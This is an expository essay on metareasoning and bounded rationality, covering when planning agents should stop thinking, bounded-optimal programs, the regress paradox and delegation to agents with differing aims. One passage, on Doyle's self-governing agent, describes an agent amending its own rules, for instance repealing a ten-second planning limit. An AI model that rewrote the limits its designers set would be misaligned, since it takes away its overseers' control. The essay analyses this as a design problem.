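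Predicting from the current run made much more difference for a simulated robot planning safe paths through an office and two coal mines. In one of the mines, average utility was 88 with the longer-range prediction and 87 with the one-step prediction, but only 56 with the full plan based on a stored profile. Looking one step ahead was nearly as good as looking further because the path planner had diminishing returns. The stored profile was a poor guide because it averaged over problems on which the planner's performance varied widely.

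Hansen and Zilberstein proved that their plan is optimal, but the proof assumes that the stored table describes the program exactly. The test results show how much that assumption can matter, but they may overstate how well the newer method performs, because all the benchmark programs had diminishing returns and the researchers chose curves that suited this pattern. A curve fitted to a run with no progress so far is flat, so it can't predict a sudden improvement that a stored profile might include. In the two-step example, an agent relying on such a curve would stop after the first step.

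### Choosing what to compute

Each of these agents has a single program and decides only how long to run it. The problem is harder for an agent that must also choose which computation to run.

In another example from Conitzer and Sandholm, a newspaper company has a few hours at night to improve the routes of its delivery lorries in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending them all on the third. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find the best division of its computing time by adding one hour at a time.

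Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete even if the company knows exactly how much each hour will save. The difficulty disappears if every profile has diminishing returns, which is the condition Dean and Boddy's scheduling method requires. But many programs need a set-up period before they improve anything, and some start improving again when they switch to a different method.

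Choosing which action to evaluate is also hard. Suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites or leave, and leaving is worth 1. Gold is worth 5 but has a one-in-eight chance of being at its site. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, and each has an even chance of being at its site. Testing for silver takes three units of time, while testing for gold or copper takes two. With five units available, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should use the remaining time to test for gold, because copper is worth less than silver. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper.

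The best second test thus depends on the result of the first. With many sites, a complete plan for every result could be enormous. Choosing only the first test is still NP-hard, even if each site allows just one test with two possible results.

The robot at the gap in the floor must choose tests that will identify its situation, and choosing such tests is *PSPACE-hard* in general. A method that could always do it efficiently could also efficiently solve every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes.

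These results concern the worst cases. Conitzer and Sandholm do not regard them as an argument against metareasoning, and they leave room for methods that usually run fast or find approximately optimal plans. But a designer can't assume that an agent will have enough time to work out how best to use it.

### Thinking while the world changes

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, study agents that choose at each step whether to follow their current policy or think about how to improve it. An agent's situation may change in either case. A drone, for example, has to keep itself in the air while it thinks, or else deal with wherever it has fallen.

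Whether an agent should think depends on its situation and on what its planner has worked out so far. Lin and colleagues define a larger planning problem in which each state combines a situation in the world with an internal state of the planner. They prove that solving this problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion. This is consistent with Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness results, because the agent here has only one planner, which it can run or pause, and running that planner to completion may take a very long time.

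The proof is little help to an agent with limited time, because it constructs the larger problem by running the planner until it finishes and recording every state it passes through. By then, the agent already has a plan and no longer needs to decide how long to spend planning. The agent would also have to decide how long to spend on metareasoning, which starts a regress. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* cites this work as proof that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning, but adds that *some* metareasoning can be better than either extreme.

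Lin and colleagues therefore approximate the value of one more round of thinking. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action, lowers these bounds as it runs, and recommends the action with the lowest bound. The more successful version of their method assumes that the next round will lower each bound by some fraction of the amount it fell in the previous round. It also assumes that this fraction is the same for every bound and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

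For example, suppose action A has a bound of 28, which fell by 2 in the last round, and action B has a bound of 30, which fell by 10. The agent would now choose A. If the fraction is greater than 1/4, B's bound will drop below A's and the agent will switch. On average, A's bound after another round will be 27, and the lower of the two bounds will be 24.75. Another round is therefore worth 2.25, and the agent should run it if it costs less than that. The calculation uses A's projected bound of 27 rather than its current 28 so that another round has value only if it might change the action.

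The tests used a simulated grid of 100 by 100 cells, where winds helped or hindered the agent on its way to a goal. In the simplest version, the agent stayed where it was while it thought. In one set of tests, a crude initial policy had an average cost of about 1,089, while a perfect policy would have cost 104 if the agent had not needed to compute it. The metareasoning agent did better than agents that planned for a fixed number of rounds before setting off, or that stopped to think with a fixed probability, even when the researchers chose the best settings for those rules afterwards. In a version where the cost of thinking was ten times higher in the starting cell than elsewhere, the agent soon moved to another cell to think.

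In a third version, the wind moved the agent while it thought, usually away from the goal. Here a fixed budget of one to three rounds at the start was close to optimal. The metareasoning agent did well in many runs, but occasionally it thought for too long and drifted into an unfamiliar cell. It had no record of how the bounds had been falling there, so it had to think again, and drifted further. It did much better when an added wind along the top of the grid could carry it back to the goal.

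In this case, mistakes about when to think were hard to undo, and a well-chosen stopping rule was safer than letting the agent judge for itself. But the designer would have had to know the right number of rounds, which varied between the test worlds.

Lin and colleagues also tried predicting the effects of several rounds at once, to avoid the weakness of the one-step estimate. The results were poor because each prediction depended on the ones before it, so errors built up. Looking further ahead had worked well for the delivery tours, where the agent had either a profile from many earlier runs or a smooth curve that fitted the program's progress. It seems to help only when the agent can predict that far with some accuracy.

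### What the designer still supplies

An agent that estimates the value of computation still relies on its designer for a measure of progress. For the delivery tours, Svegliato and colleagues divided the length of the shortest network connecting all the stops by the length of the current tour. A computer can find the shortest network quickly, and it is always shorter than any tour. But the ratio for a perfect tour differs from problem to problem, so a tour with a ratio of 0.8 could be improved a lot or not at all. The researchers also chose the kind of curve the agent used for its forecasts.

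The designer also has to supply the utility function, including the penalty for time. Svegliato and colleagues tested their method on a small wheeled robot that had to cross a room full of boxes, where more planning produced paths with a lower risk of collision. Using the same method to decide when to stop planning, the robot took a dangerous path between the boxes when the penalty for time was high and went round them when it was low.

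The agent can't tell from its own progress that the time penalty is wrong. In the last section's example, with a penalty of 0.02 per second, the best time to stop was after 16.1 seconds. If the designer enters 0.05 by mistake, the agent will stop after 6.9 seconds, with a quality of 0.50 instead of 0.80, even if it predicts the quality of its answers perfectly.

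## Who decides how long to decide: the regress and bounded optimality

In the last section's examples, deciding whether to keep planning took very little time, because the designer had compiled a table beforehand or chosen a simple formula. But if the courier should plan only for as long as planning is worth the delay, the same seems to apply to its thinking about how long to plan. This leads to an argument that no agent with limited time can decide rationally:

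1. An action is rational only if the deliberation that led to it was rational.
2. Deliberation takes time, so it is rational only if the agent has calculated that it is worth the time.
3. That calculation is also deliberation, so it has to be rational too.
4. These requirements produce an endless series of calculations, and an agent acts rationally only if it completes the series.
5. An agent with limited time can't complete an endless series, so it never acts rationally.

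Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, but people disagree about which premise is wrong.

### Adding levels

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The basic problem, D₀, is to choose an amount. Choosing takes effort, so a fuller description, D₁, also includes ways of choosing, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast. D₂ adds ways of selecting one of those methods, D₃ adds ways of making that selection, and so on. Each description seems to improve on the one before for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop.

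One reply disputes the third premise, that every calculation needs its own justification. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* (Tash 1994) discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's version. An agent has to bet on which of two products is larger, where each is the product of two five-digit binary numbers. It can multiply or guess. If a wrong guess loses 10 and guesses are right 70 per cent of the time, multiplying saves 3 on average, so the agent should multiply if the work costs less than 3. This comparison takes some effort too, but Hacking suggested that each level of deliberation needs less computation than the one below, until the agent can safely ignore the rest.

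Tash objects that the comparison is more complicated than either multiplying or guessing. The comparison may still run faster, so Hacking could be right about the time it takes. But it is quick only because it leaves out factors such as the result of the multiplication and its own running time. There are many other ways to simplify the problem, and choosing among them is harder than making the comparison.

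Some economists instead reject the fourth premise, that the agent has to complete the series. A series can have a limit even if it has no last step, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … approaches 1. Thorstad finds this approach in "Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision" (1988), by Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser, and in Barton Lipman's "How to Decide How to Decide How to …" (1991). In models like Lipman's, the levels converge on a single problem that contains every action and every way of deliberating. The best option in that problem determines what is rational at every lower level. If the best option is to book the first satisfactory hotel room, then booking that room is rational and thinking further about how to choose a hotel is not. Related theorems show that, above some level, rational choices always lead to the same action.

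Reaching the limit typically takes uncountably many levels, more than even an infinite list could hold. Thorstad doubts that such problems have much to do with the ones real agents face, since each level is much harder to solve than the last and the benefits soon shrink. There may also be no sensible solution. Mongin later found one only for agents whose deliberation leads to the same action whatever the state of the world, such as a courier that takes the bridge whether or not it is open. Even where the theorems prove that a rational choice exists, they don't give an agent with two seconds to spare a way to find it.

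### Judging the thought and the action separately

Thorstad pairs the regress with a second paradox, in which sensible deliberation leads to an action that looks irrational. A traveller wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She takes the first room that meets all four conditions, so she may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one for almost $150. Her method saves a lot of searching, but if someone showed her both rooms, she would probably change her booking. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", a conclusion most philosophers would like to avoid.

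Thorstad reviews two strategies for dealing with both paradoxes. On the first, which he calls *indirection*, whether an action is rational depends on whether the deliberation behind it was. If the traveller's method was rational, so was her booking. Simon took this view, and most later writers on bounded rationality have followed him. Lipman's approach applies the same principle at every level, so that the best way of deciding how to decide also determines which actions are rational.

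A familiar puzzle illustrates the problem with indirection. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In experiments, people take longer over this question than over a version without the trap and feel less sure of their answer, which suggests that they sense a risk of error. Double-checking every quick answer would prevent the mistake but waste a lot of time on easy questions, so the best policy may be to let a few errors through. If so, indirection implies that "10 cents" is a rational answer and that betting on it would be rational too. Thorstad thinks we should be able to call the policy good and the answer bad.

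The other existing strategy is *weakening*, which requires actions and deliberations only to be good enough. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and act, and that satisficing is a rational way to do this. He rejects the second premise, that deliberation is rational only if the agent has calculated its worth. Thorstad agrees that agents should sometimes act without further thought, but points out that this is what a reply to the regress has to establish. Satisficing doesn't establish it, because the agent could still deliberate about which standard to use, how to adjust it and in what order to examine the options.

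A weaker standard also permits too much. The philosopher Michael Slote describes a house-seller who could get a higher price with no extra delay or risk, but doesn't ask for it because a lower price is satisfactory. Simon's house-seller, by contrast, took a satisfactory offer because waiting for a better one risked losing the first.

Thorstad's own strategy, *level separation*, rejects the first premise, that an action is rational only if the deliberation behind it was rational. He judges each level directly, by whether the agent took the best option available at that level. Say the courier plans for two seconds and takes a 21-minute route, although its map contains a 20-minute route that it would have needed another five minutes to find. On his view, the courier took the wrong route but planned for the right length of time. The verdicts can differ because the time planning takes affects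 how good a method of planning is, but not how good a route is.

He rejects the second premise as well. A way of deliberating is rational if no other would have had higher expected utility, whether or not anyone calculated this. The agent faces several separate problems and doesn't have to solve them all at once. It faces a problem only at levels where it has a real choice, which for people may be just the first few. Even if someone could deliberate at the twelfth level, it would probably be best to do nothing there. People also seem to manage the second level largely without calculation, by responding to feelings of confidence or doubt about how their thinking is going.

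This is a convincing answer to the argument as stated. It means an agent can stop at the right time without having proved that the time was right. But level separation doesn't help much in building such an agent. Whether the courier should plan for two seconds or ten depends on expected utilities that it may not know, so a designer can't simply instruct it to plan for whatever time is best.

### Choosing a program

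In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian give a reply intended for people who build agents. They propose judging the agent's program, because a designer writes that program rather than choosing each action or deliberation it produces.

They argue that the other standards require things no program can deliver. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, but working that out takes time. A weaker standard, which they call *calculative rationality*, requires only that the agent eventually return the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Good's type II rationality includes the cost of thinking, but on their reading it requires the best possible deliberation for each decision. Finding that deliberation may take longer than making the decision, and an agent that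 considers only one decision at a time has no justification for settling for less. But a program deliberates many times over its lifetime, so its designer can accept some poor deliberations if the program does well on average.

A program is *bounded optimal* if it does best among all the programs its machine can run:

l_opt = arg max V(l, M, **E**), where l ranges over L_M.

M is the machine, and L_M is the set of programs it can run. **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. To find V for a program l, the designer works out what would happen if l ran on M in each environment, scores each outcome by its utility, and averages the scores, weighted by probability. "Arg max" is the program with the highest average.

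V needs no separate penalty for thinking, because time spent thinking affects what happens. A chess program that tried to search every line of play to the end would run out of time before it found the perfect move, and V would include the lost game.

Every candidate can run on the machine, so some program meets the standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them can't play legal chess, but at least one has the best average result under tournament rules.

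This reply also rejects the second premise. The best program might estimate the value of each computation before doing it, or it might always stop after two seconds. If estimating uses more time than it saves, a program that estimates has a lower V than one that doesn't. Comparing programs by V therefore covers every level of deliberation at once, and the agent doesn't have to do this itself.

Judging programs instead of actions can change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, each will betray the other in the last round, since no later cooperation is at risk. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman, which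 shows that almost complete cooperation can be stable if the players are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. A machine with too few states to count the rounds, for example, can't tell which one is last.

### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded optimal programs for a simplified mail sorter. The machine scans the handwritten postcode on a letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the more accurate ones take longer. If the next letter arrives before the machine has dealt with the current one, the machine jams. A program here is a list of networks to run in order. When the time is up or the list is finished, the machine uses the reading from the most accurate network that has finished. If none has, it rejects the letter.

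With a fixed deadline, the best program runs only the most accurate network that will finish in time. If each second instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program runs only the network with the highest q − ct, where q is its accuracy and t is its running time. In both cases, running a second network would waste time.

A list of several networks can be better when the deadline is random, provided a signal announces its arrival. Let the networks in the list finish at times T₁, T₂ and so on, with accuracies q₁, q₂ and so on, and let P(t) be the probability that the next letter has arrived by time t. The value of the list is

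V = Σ [P(Tᵢ₊₁) − P(Tᵢ)] · qᵢ.

Each term is the probability that the letter arrives while network i is the best one finished, multiplied by that network's accuracy. For the last network, P(Tᵢ₊₁) is set to 1.

For example, take three networks that need 2, 5 and 7 seconds and read 30, 50 and 70 per cent of postcodes correctly. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a rejected letter scores nothing.

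| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second network only | 2 | 0.24 |
| 5-second network only | 5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second network only | 7 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 2, 7 | 0.30 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 2, 9 | 0.28 |

The best program runs the 2-second network first, so that it has a result to act on if the letter comes early. With a fixed deadline of 8 seconds, running only the 7-second network would be better, for an accuracy of 0.70.

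Russell and Subramanian's simulation used 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. At least one best list always runs from the least to the most accurate network, but there are still 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible lists in that order. Their method builds the best list from shorter ones in roughly 1.3 million steps. The best list and the best single network both performed best when letters arrived about ten seconds apart on average. At that rate, the list's overall score, which combined accuracy, rejections and speed, was about 7 per cent higher than the single network's on the same hardware. The list's advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

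The 7 per cent figure depends on an assumed relationship between running time and accuracy, which real networks may not follow. But the proofs cover any networks with known running times and accuracies, so the designer can be sure that no other list would do better on average.

The designer has done all the sorter's metareasoning in advance and knows, before the first letter arrives, exactly what will make the machine stop. The best program for this small problem is therefore a stopping rule. That result depends on limiting the machine to programs that run networks from a fixed list. A machine that could judge each letter's legibility might do better by choosing which networks to run for each one.

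### Unknown deadlines and faster machines

These results for random deadlines require the signal, which Russell and Subramanian call a *herald*. Without one, they write, the agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". Their example is a researcher who can publish a paper now or improve it and risk someone else publishing first. They leave such cases for later work.

In the example with three networks, losing the signal lowers the best achievable average accuracy from 0.30 to 0.25. The machine has to choose in advance when to act, and gets nothing if it acts too late. Running the 2-second network first no longer helps, because the machine can't fall back on that network's answer when the next letter appears. Its best option is to run the 5-second network alone.

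Even with a herald, finding the exact best program is hopeless for most problems. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if, on a machine faster by some constant factor k, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. This has to hold in the worst case for all sufficiently complex environments:

V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**) for every program l′ and every n above some n₀.

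Here n measures the complexity of the environment, and V\* is the program's lowest score in any environment of that complexity. The same k has to work however complex the environment becomes. Computer scientists judge algorithms in a similar way, usually ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time, because their programs decide how much time to use and a late answer may be worthless. The standard doesn't guarantee good performance on the machine the designer has, particularly if k is very large.

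With this looser standard, one program can handle many kinds of time pressure. It follows the doubling schedule for contract algorithms, running the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. None of the three networks can finish in 1 second, the 2-second network is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second network is best for 8 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, this program reaches an accuracy of 0.3 after 0.5 seconds and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best list on the original machine reaches 0.3 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. The program on the faster machine is therefore never behind, whatever the probabilities of different arrival times.

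But this program can't determine on its own when to stop. If a herald announces the deadline, it can run until then. If each second carries a fixed penalty, the right time to stop depends on the penalty, and someone has to supply that information. Russell and Subramanian do this with an aspiration level, which is the quality that the best program for that penalty would reach. The program stops once its answer is that good. If the penalty is 0.1 per second, the 2-second network is best, so the aspiration level is 0.3. If it is 0.05, the 7-second network is best, and the level rises to 0.7. To calculate the level, the designer first has to solve the problem for that particular penalty.

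### The designer's problem

Tash argues that judging programs instead of decisions shifts the work to the designer without removing it. Finding the program that plays the best possible speed chess on a given computer may be as hard as finding perfect speed-chess moves. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, reports a similar objection from cognitive science, that finding the best strategy under limited resources is often as hard as solving the task itself. Some researchers add that evolution couldn't be relied on to find that strategy either.

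The designer does have one advantage, which is that a single search can serve many decisions. A sorter that handles six letters a minute handles over three million a year. If finding the best program took a day of computing, that would be less than three hundredths of a second per letter when spread over a year's letters. This is a good reason to do metareasoning in advance, but doing so works only if next year's letters resemble this year's. Russell and Subramanian assume that each letter is an independent draw from the same population and that sorting one has no effect on the next. The courier's decisions are less separate, since a late delivery in the morning changes its choices in the afternoon.

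The designer also has to know the environment, because V is an average over the environments the designer considers possible. A designer who believes that letters always arrive eight seconds apart will install only the 7-second network, which is bounded optimal for that environment. If the letters arrive every six seconds instead, the sorter will reject all of them. The 5-second network would have read half of them correctly, and the program that is best for random arrivals would have read 30 per cent.

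Learning can remove some of this uncertainty. Russell and Subramanian consider a designer who trains the networks on sample letters and estimates their accuracy. If each network is within ε of the best possible for its running time, and each accuracy estimate is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2ε_q. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overestimate the chosen program and underestimate the best one. With ε = 0.01 and ε_q = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.05. The result holds with high probability and assumes that the designer already knows the running times and how often letters arrive.

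Icard answers the objections to optimization by using the standard only to assess the agent from outside. He scores each program by how well it does the task, minus a penalty for the resources it uses. The agent doesn't have to calculate this score or even try to maximize it. By this standard, an agent sometimes should not deliberate at all, and it can act without deliberating even if it never reached that conclusion itself. The score also comes in degrees, so a designer who can't find the best program can still run two programs on the same thousand tasks and keep the one that scores higher. This makes the standard much more useful, and perhaps most designers would have to apply it this way anyway.

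Tash argues, more radically, that rationality is a property of the relationship between an agent and a designer, not of the agent alone. The agent just runs its program at whatever speed its machine allows. The designer compares that program with the alternatives and judges whether it uses its time well. This comparison also takes time, but only an outsider who treats the designer as an agent can judge whether the designer used that time well.

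Anything can be the designer or the thing designed. In an agent with metareasoning, one part acts as designer for another and can judge how well that part uses its time, but nothing inside the agent judges the designing part. Tash concludes that metareasoning may make an agent more flexible but can't establish that the agent as a whole is rational.

The roles also affect who is responsible. When a person designs a machine, Tash assigns the commitment to the person, who had to judge whether the machine was adequate for the job. If the courier keeps leaving the depot too late, the complaint should go to whoever approved its program.

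The regress therefore still applies to justification, since any judgement that an agent stopped at the right time depends on assumptions that someone could question in turn. But it doesn't prevent anyone from acting. The courier can leave after two seconds while its designer is still unsure whether three would have been better.

### Where self-examination ends

An agent could also take over some of its designer's work and improve its own program. If the courier's planning time grows with the cube of the number of stops, some research might lead it to a method whose time grows only with the square. With 50 stops, planning might then be about 50 times faster, and in hindsight the research would have been worthwhile. But the courier has to decide how much time to risk on the research before starting it. It could develop a procedure for making such decisions, then look for ways to improve that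 procedure, but if it continued like this, it would spend the whole day without delivering anything.

At some point the courier has to rely on a procedure that it hasn't compared with any alternative. It can test that procedure too, but only by relying on some other way of testing. An agent can examine more of its procedures this way, but never all of them, and the ones it has examined least influence all the rest. Similarly, a company can review its projects, and then review how it conducts those reviews, but it eventually has to stop and leave the last review unchecked.

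An agent might avoid the stack of levels by using a single procedure for everything, including improving that procedure. This is simpler, but the agent still starts with whatever version its designer installed, and it has to use the current version to judge whether the next one is better.

In practice, people stop adding levels when they expect little benefit from another one. A machine-learning engineer who tries ten settings for a model trains it ten times. Trying ten versions of the method for choosing settings takes a hundred training runs, and one more level takes a thousand. Most engineers stop well before that, because the improvements usually shrink while the work multiplies. Experience supports this, but nobody has proved that the next level wouldn't bring a large improvement.

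A designer can sometimes prove something about the part that stays fixed, for example that an agent's learning method will eventually do almost as well as the best strategy in some large class. The agent then has good reason to trust a method it never examines. The proof will still depend on an assumption about the environment, and the designer has to decide whether that assumption is realistic.

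Fast decisions are especially hard to justify one at a time. If an agent makes a decision every second and needs ten seconds to check each one, after an hour it will have made 3,600 decisions and checked 360, even with a separate processor for the checking. It would do better to check and adjust the quick method that produces the decisions. The Go program AlphaGo worked roughly like this. Its neural network suggested promising moves almost instantly, and the results of slower searches helped improve later suggestions. The programmers had fixed the method for making those improvements, and the program could not evaluate it.

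An outside designer can examine procedures that the agent can't, but only if the designer has enough time and ability. The mail sorter is an easy case, because its designer can spend hours on a choice that the machine has to make in seconds. An agent with as much time and computing power as its designer could in principle run any test that the designer could run on the agent's outermost procedure. So if no test the agent could run would show that the procedure was sound, the designer couldn't show it either.

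## Giving the system discretion over when to stop

A designer who can't work out in advance how long the courier should plan can let the courier decide. The computer scientist Jon Doyle (1988) described this kind of agent in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*. An agent capable of *rational self-government* chooses how to reason the same way it chooses what to do in the world, by comparing the expected utility of the alternatives. It controls how much it reasons and about what, and it can adopt rules for the reasoning it does automatically.

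Doyle's example is his drive to work. He packs the car and starts it without checking the engine first. If the car is broken, he has packed for nothing and has to check it anyway. Let C be the effort of a full check, c the effort of packing and starting the car, and p the probability that the car works. If pC > c, assuming that the car works is better than checking first. If a check takes 30 minutes and packing and starting the car takes 2, he should skip the check if the car is at least 7 per cent likely to work. The designer can do this calculation and give the agent the resulting rule, as the designers of most AI systems did at the time. The agent can also do the calculation itself, by estimating whether the assumption matters and how much work it would save.

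For a harder decision, Doyle's agent gradually assembles a list of options, their likely consequences and its preferences among them. As it goes, it decides whether to continue by considering how much risk it will accept, how many acceptable options it has, and whether anything it has left out is likely to change the result. It is also influenced by how much it likes the result so far, which can bias its judgement in a way that a two-second limit would not. Doyle notes that an agent with a strong preference for one option may do unusually little work on the others, or cut short reasoning that questions a favourite belief.

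Doyle still saw a need for discretion because of how *expert systems* failed. These programs applied rules taken from human specialists. A human expert can usually tell when a problem is beyond them, but these programs carried on as usual, so their designers had to make sure that nothing terrible would happen when the programs were wrong.

The designer still supplies the agent's *constitution*, which includes standing rules about its own reasoning that it follows without deliberating, such as "Never plan for more than ten seconds." In Doyle's formal account, the agent must always satisfy its current rules, but it may amend the ones it started with. A courier that repeals the ten-second rule and then plans for a minute has complied with its constitution throughout. A designer who wants a lasting limit therefore has to put it somewhere the agent can't change, such as a separate timer.

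### The 50 options again

Economists study a similar arrangement called *delegation*, in which someone hands a decision to an agent who knows more about the case but wants something slightly different. In the search through 50 options, values ran from 0 to 1 and each look subtracted 0.02 from the result. Suppose the designer gives this search to an agent that subtracts only 0.005 per look. The agent's reservation value is 1 − √(2 × 0.005) = 0.9, where the designer would have chosen 0.8. The agent takes about ten looks and accepts an option worth 0.95 on average, which it counts as a net result of 0.90. At the designer's 0.02 per look, the search subtracts 0.20 and leaves 0.75, compared with the 0.80 that the designer's own threshold would have left.

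If the agent's threshold is s below the top of the range and the designer's is s\* below it, the designer loses

(s − s\*)²/(2s).

Here the loss is 0.1²/0.2 = 0.05. An agent that overestimates the penalty for a look by the same factor, at 0.08, sets its threshold at 0.6 and also leaves the designer 0.05 worse off. An agent that assigns no penalty to looks examines all 50 options and leaves the designer with −0.02.

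Now suppose that values go no higher than 0.7, and that the agent knows this but the designer doesn't. With the right penalty per look, the agent nets 0.53, the same as a designer who knew the limit would. If the penalty is wrongly set at 0.005, the agent sets its threshold at about 0.62 and the designer still gets 0.49. The preset threshold of 0.8, which no value can reach, leaves the designer with −0.31.

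| Arrangement | Values from 0 to 1 | Values from 0 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Preset threshold of 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.31 |
| Preset threshold of 0.8, at most ten looks | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Agent that prices a look at 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Agent that prices a look at 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Agent that prices a look at 0.005, at most ten looks | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Agent that ignores the price | −0.02 | −0.31 |
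| Agent that ignores the price, at most ten looks | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The designer has to weigh how little they know about the case against how far the agent's aims differ from their own. The agent that counts each look as a loss of 0.005 is a better choice than the plain threshold of 0.8 if the chance that no value exceeds 0.7 is more than about 6 per cent. If the threshold is combined with a cap of ten looks, that chance has to be more than about 43 per cent. Much of the apparent advantage of discretion in this example comes from comparing it with a threshold that has no cap.

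The same cap also makes the agent safer to use. With at most ten looks, the agent that assigns each look a penalty of 0.005 beats the capped threshold if the chance of the lower range exceeds about 20 per cent. Even the agent that ignores the penalty does tolerably well. All these figures assume that the agent knows the range. An agent that had to discover the range would use some of its looks to do it.

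### Limited discretion

Economists usually trace the theory of delegation to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis of 1977. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, describe the tension he identified, which is that an agent with many options can find a better one but can also pursue its own objectives further. In most of this work, the principal, who delegates the decision, can't pay the agent to choose one option over another and can only decide which options to allow.

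In simple cases, the theory supports capping planning time. Suppose the right time for the courier to plan is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds. The courier knows the right time but always wants to plan for 2 seconds longer, and the designer's loss is the square of the error. A fixed budget of 5 seconds gives an average loss of 8.3. Full discretion gives a loss of 4, because the courier always plans for 2 seconds too long. If the designer lets the courier choose any time up to 8 seconds, the average loss falls to 2.9. The cap takes effect only when the right time is more than 6 seconds, and the courier then stops at 8 seconds, which is the average right time in those cases.

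In this example, the best cap is 10 seconds minus the courier's bias. Full discretion beats the fixed budget only if the bias is below about 2.9 seconds, but discretion with the best cap beats the fixed budget for any bias below 5 seconds. When the bias is 5 seconds, the courier always plans up to the cap, so it has no real discretion.

The designer's best set of permitted choices isn't always a simple range. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which it is, and shows that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the designer's. If the designer doesn't know whether the agent is trustworthy, a limit meant to restrain an untrustworthy agent may also restrain a trustworthy one, as Armstrong (1995) points out in *Delegation and Discretion*. For example, the 8-second cap stops an unbiased courier from planning for 9 seconds when it needs 9.

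### Delegated search

Kleinberg and Kleinberg ask how much a principal loses by letting an agent do the searching. In their main model, the agent examines n options, drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes one. Each option has one value for the principal and another for the agent. The principal sees only the proposed option and can accept or reject it. The principal announces beforehand that any option worth at least θ to the principal will be accepted, and the agent proposes its own favourite among those.

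With a suitable θ, the principal gets on average at least half of what they would get by choosing from the same n options themselves, however much the agent's values conflict with theirs. Suppose θ is set so that the best option has an even chance of exceeding it, and ignore ties. Let S be the sum, over all the options, of the average amount by which each exceeds θ, counting zero when it falls short. The best option is worth at most θ + S on average. Some option exceeds θ half the time, which gives the principal at least θ/2 on average. Whenever an option exceeds θ, there is at least an even chance that no other does, in which case the agent has to propose that one. This adds at least S/2. The principal therefore gets at least (θ + S)/2 on average, which is at least half the average value of the best option.

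The proof uses *prophet inequalities*, which compare a gambler who must take or leave each prize as it appears with a prophet who knows all the prizes in advance. If the agent's options are ranked from its most to its least preferred, the agent proposes the first that clears θ, as the gambler would.

The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, if the two sets of values are independent and vary continuously. If the principal can also observe what the proposal is worth to the agent, it can set a higher bar for options the agent likes a lot, and the guarantee approaches 74.5 per cent when there are many options. These figures are for the worst case. Suppose there are 50 options with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent's tastes are independent of the principal's. The agent's free choice is then worth 0.50 to the principal on average. Accepting only options worth at least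 0.91 to the principal raises this to about 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the best of the 50.

These results have an important gap for a designer deciding whether to give up control over stopping, because the number of options is fixed. The agent can choose what to propose but not how long to search. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also study agents that incur a search cost for each option they investigate and can stop when they like, but in that model each option is either feasible or not, and everyone knows its value if it is. The principal also counts the agent's search costs as a loss. A suitable rule again secures at least half of what the principal could net by searching alone.

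For example, suppose an agent can investigate two options at a cost of 1 each, and each has an even chance of being feasible. Option A is worth 10 to the designer and 4 to the agent, while B is worth 3 to the designer and 9 to the agent. The designer would try A first, and B only if A failed, and would net 4.25 on average. The agent would start with B and stop if it was feasible, which reduces the designer's average to 2.5. If the designer refuses to accept B, the agent investigates only A and the designer nets 4 on average.

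The guarantee no longer holds when options have more than two possible outcomes. Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022), in *Delegated Pandora's Box*, show that the principal's share can then shrink towards zero as the number of options grows, even if the principal pays all the search costs.

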